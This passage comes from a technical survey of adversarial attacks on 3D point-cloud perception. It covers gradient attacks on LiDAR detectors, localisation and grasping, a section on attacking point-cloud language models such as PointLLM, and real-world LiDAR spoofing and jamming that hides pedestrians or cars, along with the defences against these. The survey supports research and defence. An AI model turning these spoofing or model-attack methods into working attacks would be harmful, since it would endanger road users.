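where the brackets mean rounding down. This number stays constant while the point moves inside its cell and jumps when the point crosses a border. Its derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the borders.

Some gradient still gets through, because the network also receives each point's exact coordinates. If pillars are 16 centimetres wide, a point at 0.95 metres belongs to the pillar that runs from 0.80 to 0.96 metres. The gradient describes how this pillar's features change as the point moves within it. It doesn't describe what happens if the point moves 2 centimetres outwards into the next pillar, which may have been empty. An attacker can reassign the points to pillars after every step, or use a search that needs no gradients. A gradient attack may therefore fail because the gradient is poor, even if the detector isn't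 robust.

In practice, attacks often succeed with the incomplete gradient. *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2022) reports that PGD with a limit of 10 centimetres per point cut the mAP of PointPillars on KITTI from 67.22% to 4.89%, while the shape of a typical car remained recognisable. Most of the detectors were about equally robust under small limits and differed clearly only under larger ones.

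### Hiding a car by changing a few slices of the scan

In *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack*, You, Xu and Demetriou (2026) looked for the smallest part of the scan that an attacker has to change to hide an object, instead of shifting every point in the street. They divided the sensor's view into frustums, here vertical slices one degree wide, and let the attacker delete the points in a slice or slide them nearer or farther along their laser beams.

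To choose the slices, they use integrated gradients, a method for explaining a network's output. A plain gradient can be misleading because it describes only tiny movements around the current position. Integrated gradients instead follow each point $p_j$ of the object along a line from a base point $b$, here the nearest corner of the region around the object, in 25 steps:

$$p_j' = b + \frac{N}{25}(p_j - b), \qquad N = 1, \dots, 25$$

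The method collects the gradients of the detector's output at every step and combines them into one value per point, which estimates how much that point contributed to the detection. You et al. then sort these values into a 64 by 32 grid aligned with the object's box and add up the grids from many scenes to get one map for all cars, which they compute once and reuse. The edges of the box matter most on these maps, in particular the left corner for PointPillars and an L-shaped strip for SECOND, a voxel-based detector.

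During the attack, the map ranks the slices and the attacker changes the highest-ranked ones first. The comparison is with simulated versions of two earlier attacks, HFR and PRA, which change slices around the centre of the object:

| Target | Slices changed | Map-guided attack | HFR | PRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars at 5 to 8 metres, nuScenes | 20 | 96.6% hidden | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| Pedestrians within 20 metres, KITTI | 3 | 97.0% hidden | 74.3% | 73.6% |

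The guided attack matched the earlier ones with half as many slices on nuScenes and three quarters as many on KITTI. Deleting the points worked about as well as shifting them, so the choice of slices mattered more than how the attack altered the points in them.

You et al. describe the attacker as black-box because the attack needs no access to the target's parameters. Making the map requires gradients, but they can come from a different detector. With 30 slices, a map made from PointPillars hid 94.8% of cars from SECOND, while one made from SECOND itself hid 88.1%.

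Distant cars were easier to hide, and five slices were enough to hide 94.5% of cars at around 25 metres. You et al. attribute this to sparser points and weaker detection at long range. Geometry probably contributes too. A car 1.8 metres wide, seen from behind, spans about 16 degrees at 6.5 metres but only 4 degrees at 25 metres, so five slices can cover the whole car at the longer distance.

Hidden objects are also hard to notice afterwards. A car blocks the laser and leaves an empty "shadow" behind it, so a shadow with no detected car could reveal the attack. However, a check of this kind, which You et al. built from an earlier proposal, raised false alarms in 61% of unattacked KITTI scenes because ordinary sparse background looked like a shadow.

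All these results are for detection in single scans. A car normally tracks objects from scan to scan, so one missed detection might not change its path. The experiments did not include a planner, so they could not test this.

### LiDAR-SHIELD: several attacks on the same models

Comparing detectors is difficult when the code for every attack depends on a particular model. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2026) presents a test framework that keeps each model in its own software environment. The model only has to support requests for basic information, predictions and gradients.

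The detection tests cover SECOND and PointPillars on KITTI and on 3,000 frames from CARLA, a driving simulator. PGD shifts each point by at most 5, 7 or 10 centimetres over 40 steps. The removal attack deletes up to 1.5% of the points, starting with those that have the largest gradients. The third attack adds 300 points in sensitive places and lets them move by up to 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 metres. The table gives the percentage of its normal mAP that each detector kept:

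| Attack | SECOND, KITTI | PointPillars, KITTI | SECOND, CARLA | PointPillars, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift, 5 cm | 90.9 | 33.0 | 89.1 | 22.8 |
| Shift, 10 cm | 65.5 | 10.6 | 73.2 | 3.5 |
| Remove 1.5% | 68.0 | 57.4 | 85.3 | 80.0 |
| Add 300, 0.5 m | 65.3 | 75.8 | 78.5 | 93.9 |
| Add 300, 0.7 m | 71.1 | 76.8 | 77.2 | 89.7 |

The result for PointPillars under 10-centimetre shifts is close to the 2022 result, in which it kept about 7%. Gkillas and colleagues suggest that voxel detectors like SECOND are less sensitive to shifted points than pillar detectors. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if SECOND's gradients were less useful for constructing the attack. SECOND isn't more robust in general, since it lost more than PointPillars when the attack added points.

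On KITTI, adding points did less damage with a limit of 0.7 metres than with 0.5. The larger limit allows every change that the smaller one does, so an optimal attack would do at least as much damage at 0.7 metres. The optimisation evidently missed better solutions, and the detectors' true worst-case performance is lower than the table suggests.

The framework also includes LiDAttack, a black-box method that adds 20 points near the target and evolves their positions by trial and error, with up to 1,000 queries per object. It reduced SECOND's mAP on KITTI from 70.4 to 52.5, about as large a relative loss as the 300 white-box points caused. Gkillas and colleagues used CARLA only as a source of scans, although it can simulate a complete self-driving car, so they didn't measure the effect on driving either.

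### Labelling every point

Semantic segmentation gives each point a label such as road, pavement, car or person. Planners can use these labels to decide where it is safe to drive, so an attack that relabels pavement as road could lead to a path across the pavement. The usual score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the number of points that both the model and the correct labels assign to that class by the number that at least one of them assigns to it, then averages the results over the classes.

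LiDAR-SHIELD attacks three segmentation networks that first turn the scan into a range image, a grid with one row per laser and one column per horizontal angle. The attacks change the values in this image, not the points. The paper gives no physical unit for the limits on these changes, so they can't be compared with the limits in centimetres used for detectors.

On SemanticKITTI, a version of KITTI with a label for every point, the network LENet reached an mIoU of 64.7 without an attack. PGD with a limit of 0.3 lowered it to 38.3. Square Attack, a black-box method that changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help, lowered it to 19.5 with the same limit and 1,000 queries. PGD uses the network's gradients, so it should do at least as well as Square Attack, and 38.3 is far from the worst case. PGD's step size may be one reason for its weaker result. Each of its 40 steps was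 a fortieth of the limit, so a value could reach the limit only if every step went in the same direction.

Under the same PGD budget, LENet and the other two networks, CENet and FIDNet, each lost 17 or 18 points, so this result gives no reason to prefer one of them for its robustness.

### Completing a partial shape

A sensor captures only the near side of an object, so some robots use a completion network to fill in the rest. The network outputs a whole shape instead of a label, and an attacker can try to make it complete one object as another. *PointCA* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presented the first attack of this kind.

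Completion networks usually have an encoder, which compresses the partial scan into a code, and a decoder, which turns the code into a full shape. PointCA has two versions. The geometric version needs the full target shape and minimises the Chamfer distance between that shape and the network's output. The latent version needs only a partial scan of the target and makes the code of the altered scan similar to the target's code.

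Partial scans are dense in some places and thin in others, and a shift that is invisible in a thin area can stand out in a dense one. PointCA therefore sets a separate limit for every point:

$$\epsilon_i = \eta \, (d_i + t \, \sigma_i)$$

Here $d_i$ is the average distance from point $i$ to its nearest neighbours, $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of those distances, and $\eta$ and $t$ are constants. This rule allows points in sparse areas to move farther. For the same total change, it gave better results and fewer stray points than a single limit for all points.

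Hu and colleagues attacked four completion networks on simulated depth-camera scans of ModelNet10, the ten-class version of ModelNet40, using 9,000 source-target pairs. They divided the error between the output and the target shape by the network's error when completing a real scan of the target, so a ratio of 1 means that the altered scan works as well as a real one. For the network PCN, the geometric attack reached 1.36 and the latent attack 1.74 at the largest budget, compared with 4.39 for random noise. Changes designed to fool a classifier scored 4.54, so an attack on one task can be useless against another.

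The study also tested how the error affects a classifier that receives the completed shape. PointNet++ correctly classified 77.9% of PCN's normal outputs but only 16.7% after the geometric attack, and 43.2% of the attacked shapes received the label the attacker wanted. The targets were fairly easy, because for each source object Hu and colleagues chose the five most similar shapes from every other class. Deleting stray points before completion helped PCN considerably, but the other three networks still made about 2.5 times their normal error.

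A robot that uses a completed shape to plan a path around an object, or to grip it, could misjudge where the object ends. PointCA measured the effect on classifiers and didn't include a robot.

### Matching a scan to a map

Many robots find their position by laying the current scan over a stored map. The standard algorithm, iterative closest point (ICP), doesn't need a neural network. It pairs each scan point $p_i$ with the nearest map point $q_i$, finds the rotation $R$ and translation $t$ that bring the pairs closest together, moves the scan accordingly and starts again with new pairs. The common point-to-plane version minimises

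$$\sum_i \big( n_i \cdot (R p_i + t - q_i) \big)^2$$

where $n_i$ is the direction perpendicular to the surface at $q_i$, so a point may slide along a wall at no cost.

In *Prepared for the Worst*, Zhang, Laconte and colleagues (2024) trained a network to alter scans so as to maximise ICP's error. During training, they used a version of ICP that passes gradients back to the network, and they penalised shifts beyond a chosen limit. The trained network produces an altered scan in a single pass. They tested it on about 32 kilometres of driving from Boreas, a data set that includes rain and snow, and compared it with two simple attacks. One slides the whole scan in a random direction, and the other moves each point perpendicular to the surface it lies on.

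| Limit per point | Whole scan slides | Points move off their surfaces | Learned attack | Learned attack beats the second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.16 m error | 1.31 m | 1.86 m | 98.2% of scans |
| 3 m | 3.14 m | 3.57 m | 4.47 m | 94.6% |
| 5 m | 5.07 m | 5.21 m | 6.48 m | 88.3% |

Without an attack, the average error was 0.07 metres. The paper's main claim, that its attack beats the baselines more than 88% of the time, comes from the hardest comparison in the table. But the baselines are modest, because shifting a whole scan by a metre moves the estimated position by about a metre almost by definition.

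These perturbations are larger than those on ModelNet40. Zhang and colleagues used an attack to search for the worst errors that snow or a passing truck could cause in ICP. With perturbations limited to one metre, errors stayed below 2.2 metres at most locations but reached 3 to 5 metres at a few, including intersections and roads beside car parks, where the scan contains few landmarks. An older method based on a formula found larger errors in structured places such as highways lined with buildings, so the learned attack doesn't always find the maximum either.

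A planner starts from the car's estimated position. If the car is in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide, a sideways error of 1.86 metres would put its estimated centre just across the line, and the car might steer away from the middle to compensate. Real cars also use wheel sensors and earlier positions, which could catch such a jump. Zhang and colleagues attacked ICP on single scans and left the full localisation system to future work.

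### Grasping and manipulation

A grasping robot typically generates many candidate grips, scores them and carries out the highest-scoring one. *PointNetGPD* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2018) scores each grip with a small network that takes the points inside the gripper as input. A false high score would send the arm to a grip that fails, or towards a person's hand.

Attacks on classifiers suggest that such a network would be easy to fool, but there is little direct evidence. *AdvGrasp* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls research on the subject "relatively limited". It describes a 2024 attack by Alharthi and Brandão that lowered predicted grasp quality by changing a single pixel or placing a barely visible ball in the scene, but that attack targeted networks that take images. A wrong score also doesn't always mean the robot will drop the object. In an example from *AdvGrasp*, a grip with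 a high score failed and one with a low score held.

AdvGrasp changes an object's shape and leaves the sensor data alone. The new shape makes gravity twist the object harder in the gripper and puts the fingers on surfaces less suited to gripping. To test this, the researchers 3D-printed a can, a bottle and an altered version of each, then filled all four with lead so that each weighed one kilogram. A real gripper lifted both originals and dropped both altered versions.

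This experiment measured a real robot's behavior, but the attack didn't fool the robot's perception. The gripper repeated a grip chosen for the original shape on an object that was harder to hold. In simulation with two fingers, the combined attack raised the force needed to lift 14 of 20 objects and lowered it for the other six.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Adversarial Quality Policy for Safe Grasping*, use adversarial patches in colour and depth images to protect people. Their software inserts a patch over a person's hand in both images to steer the robot towards grips elsewhere. They had to rebalance the two parts of the patch because grasping networks react more strongly to depth than to colour. They report that the method worked on standard data sets and on a cobot, a robot built to work beside people.

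Newer robots often use a learned policy that turns sensor data directly into arm movements, with no separate planner to catch a mistake. Published attacks on such policies mainly use camera images, and *Beyond the Patch* (2026) also describes attacks that disrupt motion planners by rearranging objects in the workspace. *EquiForm* (2026) warns that policies using point clouds usually assume clean geometry, but it studies noise and missing points, not attacks. None of the results in this section come from radar, so they don't show how vulnerable it is.

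### Language models that take point clouds

PointLLM and GPT4Point connect a point-cloud encoder to a language model, so a user can ask what an object is or what it is for. Liu and Cheung (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models*, attacked both with full access to their parameters. Their vision attack pushes the encoder's output away from its original value or towards the output for another object. Their caption attack makes the correct description less likely or a chosen one more likely.

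The vision attack made PointLLM give a wrong answer in 85.4% of cases on ModelNet40, and GPT4Point in 92.9%. Making them name a specific wrong object was much harder, with success rates between 12.1% and 20.8% across both attacks and two data sets.

Both findings need some caution. The first includes mistakes the models would have made without an attack, and these may be common, since the models' descriptions of unaltered objects scored only 46.6 and 48.4 out of 100, with GPT-4 as the judge. (The vision attack lowered these scores to 26.4 and 9.9.)

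Liu and Cheung read the second finding as a sign that 3D models resist targeted attacks better than image models do. However, the caption attack succeeded only 16.0% to 23.9% of the time even with no limit on how far the points could move. An attacker without a limit could replace the object with the target, and the model would then name it as reliably as it names any other object. The low rates are therefore at least partly due to the optimisation getting stuck. When Liu and Cheung changed the encoder's output directly instead of the points, success rose to between 48.9% and 84.5%, so the difficulty lies in the encoder.

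If a robot used such a model to follow instructions, a wrong description could make it pick up the wrong object. Liu and Cheung cite experiments in which adversarial patches led camera-based robots to take unsafe actions. They tested their own attacks on labels and descriptions of single objects, without a robot. Many models that describe whole scenes don't pass gradients from the text back to the points, so these attacks would need changes before anyone could try them on those models.

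## Can an attacker do this to a real sensor?

Researchers have made a real LiDAR miss a pedestrian and detect a wall that wasn't there, in both cases on a moving vehicle. Unlike attacks computed on recorded files, the ones that succeed on real sensors overwrite a large part of the scan. A laser can't deliver most of the small, precise shifts that PGD computes.

### What an outside laser can change

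The scanning mechanism sets the direction of each LiDAR point, and light from outside can't alter it. An attacker who sends false pulses into the sensor can therefore move a point nearer or farther along its beam but never sideways. With the sensor at the origin, a point $x$ can only go to

$$x' = x + \delta \, \frac{x}{\|x\|}$$

so the attacker controls one number, $\delta$, instead of three coordinates. Gkillas and colleagues, whose tests edit the data directly, let each point move in any direction and added 300 points without requiring them to lie on a beam.

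Timing limits how precisely an attacker can place a point. By the range formula, a pulse that arrives one nanosecond late moves the point by 15 centimetres. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) improved on earlier equipment but still measured errors of about 10 centimetres for single points and about 35 centimetres for the whole pattern from one scan to the next. The PGD attack that cut PointPillars' mAP to a tenth of its normal value used shifts of at most 10 centimetres. Spoofing errors that large would blur the pattern of shifts the attack depends on.

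The false light also has to enter the receiver, so the attack works only within a window of horizontal angles and requires accurate aim if the car is moving. Many sensors report only the strongest return of each pulse, so a false point normally replaces a real one.

A solid surface blocks the sensor's beam, so nothing behind it returns a point. This is also true of any solid object an attacker leaves in the street. An attacker with a laser can make a scan that breaks this rule, because a strong false pulse can drown out the real reflection and put a point behind a wall. Several defences look for such physically impossible scans.

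### False obstacles from a few points

In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) attacked a Velodyne VLP-16, a 16-laser lidar sensor, on a stationary indoor rig. From more than 10 metres away, they could place about 100 false points, 60 of them reliably, within a window 8 degrees wide. By comparison, a real car a few metres ahead can return a thousand points or more.

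The researchers first tried recorded patterns of false points, 100 directions around the car and 100 random shapes of 160 points, but Apollo, the open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, never reported an obstacle. They then used the gradients of Apollo's network to choose the pattern's angle, distance and height. Plain optimisation kept getting stuck, so they started it from many positions. With 60 points, the attack then created an obstacle 2 to 8 metres ahead in about 75% of cases. Apollo contributed to the result, in one case by merging 20 false points with reflections from the road into an obstacle of 283 points.

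Cao and colleagues recorded the false points with the VLP-16 and merged them into street scans from a 64-laser model, so the 75% doesn't come from a complete attack on any one sensor. They note, however, that an attacker can't reach more vertical angles on a 64-laser sensor than on a 16-laser one. They tested the effects on driving in a simulator where the car does exactly what it plans. The false obstacle stopped a car from 43 km/h within a second, which is harder braking than most real cars can manage. It also kept a waiting car from moving after the light turned green.

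*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) raised the number of false points that could be reliably injected into the VLP-16 to 200 and removed the need for access to the network. A car that is far away or mostly hidden returns few points, and detectors have learned to recognize these sparse patterns as cars. The attack copies one of these patterns and places it 5 to 8 metres ahead, where a real car in plain view would return far more points. This worked in about 80% of cases, again with a stationary sensor and false points merged into recorded scans.

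### Making obstacles disappear

Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022), in *You Can't See Me*, used false returns to delete real points. Sensors and driving software discard very close returns, often those within a metre, because measurements at that range are unreliable. A strong false return at that range replaces the real one and is then discarded. This happens before the data reaches the detector, so the attacker needs no knowledge of the network and no carefully optimised pattern.

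On a VLP-16 up to 10 metres from the attacker's device, the method cleared a window 45 degrees wide. At a distance $d$ from the sensor, a window of angle $\theta$ is $2d\sin(\theta/2)$ wide, so this one is 7.7 metres wide at 10 metres. The team also followed a moving car with the laser, and at 5 km/h the attack removed 90% of an obstacle's points in 92.7% of cases. The resulting collisions, with a pedestrian at a crossing and with a stopping vehicle, happened in a simulator under ideal conditions for the attacker.

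### What newer sensors block

All of this early work used the VLP-16, which fires its lasers in a predictable order. Sato and colleagues tested nine models, six of them newer, on stationary rigs. Five of the newer sensors randomly vary the time between pulses. The sixth, the Hesai XT32, appears to code its pulses by sending them in pairs and accepting only returns with the right gap between them. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop LiDARs from interfering with one another.

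For seven of the sensors, the study reports how many false points the researchers could inject and how many real points they could remove with a new method, described below:

| Sensor | Feature that affects attacks | Points injected | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | none | 6,523 | 5,358 |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | fires two lasers at once | 9,711 | 8,778 |
| Livox Horizon | random timing | 19,182 | about 19,200 |
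| RoboSense Helios | random timing | 3,203 | 4,108 |
| Intel L515 | random timing | 321 | about 206,000 |
| Ouster OS1-32 | random timing, unusual wavelength | 28 | 28 |
| Hesai XT32 | coded pulses | 113 | 113 |

On the VLP-16, an attacker could inject 6,500 false points across more than 80 degrees. A complete car needs only about 2,000 points across 15 degrees, so the attacker could draw one without exploiting a weakness in the detector. But the VLP-16 was the only sensor on which the attacker could choose the shape. On the VLP-32c, false points came in pairs at the same distance, and on sensors with random timing they landed at unpredictable distances.

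Sato and colleagues tested how random timing affects detectors by simulating the false points of a car with the timing errors of five sensors. The fake car fooled five detectors trained on KITTI in 80% to 100% of cases when there were no timing errors. Adding the errors reduced the average success rates to between 16% and 34%. The simulation probably overstates this protection. The timing of the Helios sensor varies by about 5 nanoseconds, which the paper's formula converts to 0.75 metres, but the simulation used 1.5 metres. It also used about twice the formula's value for each of the other four sensors.

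Training data mattered even more than timing. A PointPillars model trained on nuScenes detected the fake car every time despite the timing errors, while one trained on Waymo data detected it 16% of the time. The nuScenes model detects a car from as few as 10 points, so an attacker can easily make it detect a fake car but will struggle to hide a real one. The models that best resisted fake cars were the easiest to hide a real car from.

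Removing points is harder to prevent. The method from *You Can't See Me* fails on the newer sensors because it has to predict when each laser fires. Sato and colleagues replaced it with a kind of jamming called high-frequency removal (HFR), in which the attacker sends pulses faster than the sensor does. Nearly every measurement in the window then picks up a false return, and the real points scatter to random distances. In an outdoor test with everything stationary, Apollo stopped detecting five cars for more than ten seconds.

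They then simulated Apollo driving towards a stationary car at 40 km/h. With the VLP-16, the VLP-32c and the Helios, every trial ended in a collision if the attack began at 18 metres or more. When it began at 10 metres, only one of 30 trials ended in a collision. With the XT32, which uses coded pulses, there were no collisions, although the attack still hid the car from Apollo's detector in up to 32% of individual scans.

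### From a parking lot to 60 km/h

Earlier tests on moving targets avoided most of the difficulty of aiming. The car in *You Can't See Me* moved at 5 km/h. *Navigating Threats* describes another attack, PLA-LiDAR, as able to inject thousands of points, but the attacker's vehicle and the target drove at similar speeds, so the laser hardly had to turn.

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack from the roadside. The attack device detected the LiDAR on an approaching car from 110 metres away and kept a laser on it while the car travelled at up to 60 km/h. A person drove the car on a closed road, and the attack tried to hide a pedestrian standing two metres beside the lane.

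The published success rates count every scan in which the detector missed the pedestrian, including those it would have missed anyway. The table therefore compares the share of scans missed without the attack to the share missed in the attacked runs at 60 km/h.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, no attack | Livox Horizon, attacked | Hesai AT128, no attack | Hesai AT128, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
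| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

With the Horizon, which has random timing, the attack hid the pedestrian until the car was about 20 metres away. That is the braking distance at 60 km/h, without any time to react. With the AT128, which has coded pulses, the attack made no difference at 20 to 30 metres, where the detector missed the pedestrian in half of the scans with or without the attack. Sato and colleagues attribute the weaker result to their device often failing to pick up the LiDAR's light, which this attack needs as a trigger.

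The attack on the AT128 was a new version of HFR that sends pulses only while the sensor scans the target. On a stationary XT32, the sensor that had prevented every simulated collision, this attack removed 96% of the points in a window 20 degrees wide, and a real car 12 metres away went undetected in 98% of scans. The attack needs a narrow window, and it removed only 38% of the points when the window was 60 degrees wide.

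In a final test, the driving software Autoware controlled a small vehicle with a VLP-32c. The vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into it at 5 km/h under attack. In a separate run at 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped in front of a wall of false points and stayed there as long as the attack lasted. This test is the most direct evidence of harm, but it isn't evidence about adversarial examples, because Autoware found obstacles by grouping neighbouring points rather than by using a neural network.

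None of these tests covers the robotaxis now on the road. Waymo, for example, builds its own LiDARs and doesn't sell them, so the researchers couldn't test them. Sato and colleagues warned companies that use LiDAR in automated cars before publishing the road tests.

### Moving the car on its own map

False points can also interfere with matching scans to a map. The learned attack on ICP in the previous section shifted points in recorded scans, but *SLAMSpoof* (2025) used a laser against real ground vehicles. It caused position errors of at least 4.2 metres, more than the width of a lane, in all three localisation methods it tested. It chooses where to attack from by calculating how strongly each scan point affects the match.

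Streets with many distinctive features were harder to attack, because the remaining real points were enough to locate the car. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) made the attack more effective in such places by changing the false pattern over time. The paper also proposes a defence that estimates the car's movement from its inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation and don't depend on light. If the LiDAR data shows a jump that is missing from the inertial data, the system can reject it. Nagata and colleagues report that this detected the attacks accurately and reduced the drift.

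### Objects and mirrors

An attacker can also change the scene instead of interfering with the sensor. *SoK* (2022), a review of attacks on robotic vehicles, notes that lasers, specially shaped objects and ordinary objects in chosen places can all produce the same false points. With an object, the attacker doesn't have to time or aim a laser. The sensor also can't filter out the object's reflections by randomizing its timing or coding its pulses, because the reflections come from its own light. But someone has to put the object there, and it stays behind as evidence.

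Tu and colleagues (2020) designed an object to sit on a car's roof. According to *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021), it hid the whole car from LiDAR detection in 80% of cases. They tested it in simulation, by inserting the object into recorded scans, so there is no attack distance or driving speed to compare with those of the laser tests.

In *Can We Use Arbitrary Objects to Attack LiDAR Perception in Autonomous Driving?*, Zhu et al. (2021) focused on where to put objects instead of what shape to make them. They searched for places around a car where a few extra points would hide it, and then put reflective objects there. They reported a success rate above 90% and also tried the attack in the real world with two drones. You et al. criticise the search because it added points to the data without checking whether something in front would block them. They also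 note that the map of effective places is based on 100 samples from a single data set and covers only cars.

An attacker can use a mirror to mislead a LiDAR sensor, because the sensor calculates each point's position as if light travelled straight out and back. Suppose a mirror 10 metres away deflects a beam to a wall 5 metres to the side. The light has travelled 15 metres each way, so the sensor records a point 15 metres straight ahead, behind the mirror. If the mirror deflects the beam into the sky, nothing comes back, and Kim and Kaur explain that LiDAR systems treat a missing return as empty space. Depending on its angle, the mirror can therefore add a false surface or hide a real one. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) studies such mirrors as a way to deceive self-driving cars.

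An attacker can also use electromagnetic interference instead of light. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) disturbs the sensor's receiver and beam steering this way, and the interference can work even though manufacturers test for it.

### Do the scans make physical sense?

CARLO, a defence from the 2020 paper that raised the number of false points to 200, checks whether a reported object blocks light as a solid one would. If many beams pass through a supposed car's bounding box and hit the road behind it, the car is probably fake. CARLO cut the success rate of the paper's own attack from about 80% to 5.5%. Shadow-Catcher (Hau and colleagues, 2021) instead checks the shadow behind the object, and identified abnormal shadows with more than 94% accuracy.

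Both checks assume that the attacker can't produce a complete car. Sato and colleagues showed that this is no longer true for the VLP-16. A pattern of 2,000 points replaces the beams that would have passed through the fake car, so the box is no longer empty and there is a shadow behind it. The assumption is safer on the newer sensors they tested, where false points can't form a chosen shape.

Neither check was designed for missing objects. CARLO examines the boxes that a detector reports, and a hidden pedestrian has no box. Cao and colleagues confirmed that it doesn't stop their removal attack and proposed two other checks:

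| Check | Attacks detected | Normal cases correctly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow without an object | 91.2% | 82.5% |
| Horizontal angles of the points | 100% | 99.98% |

The shadow check raises a false alarm in 17.5% of normal cases, which is too many for a car that scans its surroundings ten times a second. The angle check did far better, but its figures apply to an attack that leaves whole directions empty. HFR fills those directions with random points, so an attacker who knows about the check could switch to HFR.

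The Sato team expects the attack to be easy to detect from this randomness, which is rare in normal scans. Recovering the hidden object is much harder. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that a jammed point cloud is close to pure noise, so a filter that cleans the points afterwards has nothing to restore. Its method reconstructs the scene from the full waveform, the complete record of the light that reached the receiver, which a normal LiDAR reduces to a few points.

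A car that detects jamming but can't undo it has to slow down or stop. This prevents a crash, but an attacker who only wants to block traffic still succeeds.

### Consistency over time

A fake object also has to move like a real one. The 35-centimetre error between scans would make a parked car seem to jump back and forth at several metres per second. A method from You, Hau and Demetriou (2021) compared detected objects with predictions from earlier scans and caught 91% of fake cars. An attacker with steadier timing could reduce the jumps. In the 2019 study, the false obstacle kept working in more than 75% of cases over the next 15 scans, about 1.5 seconds.

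Tracking also helps against removal, because a single detection can keep an object in the car's memory for a while. Sato and colleagues think this is why hiding another car in up to 32% of the XT32's scans caused no collisions. Tracking doesn't help against an attack that works almost continuously. In one simulated collision using the Helios, the detector briefly found the hidden car but lost it again before the impact.

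### Stronger codes and a second kind of sensor

The XT32's code is so simple that some false pulses match it by chance. A more complex code would need more pulses per measurement, but eye safety limits the total power. If a sensor splits the same power over $N$ pulses, its range shrinks by a factor of about $\sqrt{N}$, so four pulses would halve it. Random timing doesn't reduce range or endanger eyes, and Sato and colleagues recommend it for all future LiDARs. However, it gave little protection against jamming in the simulated collisions and in the road test with the Horizon.

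Cameras and radar don't respond to the attacker's LiDAR pulses in the same way, so combining them with LiDAR should make an attack harder. How much harder depends on how the system combines them. When Cao and colleagues removed an obstacle's LiDAR points but left the camera images unchanged, three systems that combine camera and LiDAR data detected the obstacle 43% to 76% less often. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on the sensors of self-driving cars, concludes that removing LiDAR points leads to a collision if LiDAR dominates the combined result and the attack continues without long gaps at close range.

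A second LiDAR adds less protection than a different kind of sensor. An attacker can point a second laser at it. Sato and colleagues note that LiDARs on the same car usually cover separate areas to avoid interference, so one laser may be enough. Even a camera isn't fully independent of the LiDAR, because a solid object can affect both. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed objects to fool both sensors in *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR*.

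## Does high dimensionality make attacks easier?

Darabi, Jayasuriya and colleagues (2024) write in *Enhancing 3D Robotic Vision Robustness by Minimizing Adversarial Mutual Information* that the high dimensionality and sparsity of 3D sensor data "greatly expand the attack surface" and exponentially increase the number of potential adversarial examples. They use this claim to motivate a new training method, but their experiments test only the method. Dimensionality and sparsity also need separate tests, because adding points to a cloud raises its dimension but makes it less sparse.

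The number of possible perturbations grows exponentially with dimension. If an attacker may move each of the 3,072 coordinates of a 1,024-point cloud up or down by a fixed amount, there are $2^{3072}$ possible results, a number with 925 digits. But the number of harmless changes grows just as fast, and an attacker needs only one change that works. The difficulty of an attack depends on how small a successful change can be and how hard it is to find. A white-box attacker can use the gradient to search with little computation in any dimension.

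Adding coordinates doesn't enlarge the attack surface in the strict sense, because a LiDAR that reports twice as many points still takes in light through the same receiver.

### How many dimensions a point cloud has

A 1,024-point cloud has 3,072 coordinates, the same number of values as a 32-by-32-pixel colour image from the standard benchmark CIFAR-10. The single-object clouds in most attack papers are low-dimensional by the standards of computer vision.

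A full LiDAR scan with 120,000 points has 360,000 coordinates, or 480,000 numbers including intensity, as many as a colour image of 400 by 400 pixels. Dimension alone therefore doesn't distinguish point clouds from images.

An attacker outside the sensor also controls far fewer numbers than the network receives. A laser can move points only along their beams, so the attacker can change only each point's distance. Even when Sato and colleagues injected 6,523 false points into a VLP-16, they could choose at most 6,523 numbers.

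### Small shifts that add up

A long-standing explanation of adversarial examples treats a network as roughly linear near a given input. Alonso, Li and Li (2026), in *Beyond Defenses*, apply it to point clouds. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$. An attacker who moves every coordinate by $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, changes the output by

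$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change is only $\epsilon \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. When all $n$ weights have the same magnitude $w$, the attack produces a change of $n \epsilon w$, while random signs typically produce a change of $\sqrt{n}\, \epsilon w$. The attack's effect is therefore $\sqrt{n}$ times as large, or about 55 times for 3,072 coordinates and 600 times for 360,000.

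This helps to explain why a network can tolerate noise and still fail under an attack with smaller shifts. Whether the attack gets stronger with dimension depends on the weights. If they stay the same size as $n$ grows, the attack's effect grows in proportion to $n$. In practice, networks with more inputs usually start training with smaller weights, around $1/\sqrt{n}$, to keep the sum in the same range. The effect is then about $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves this square-root growth for many standard image networks, but only before they are trained.

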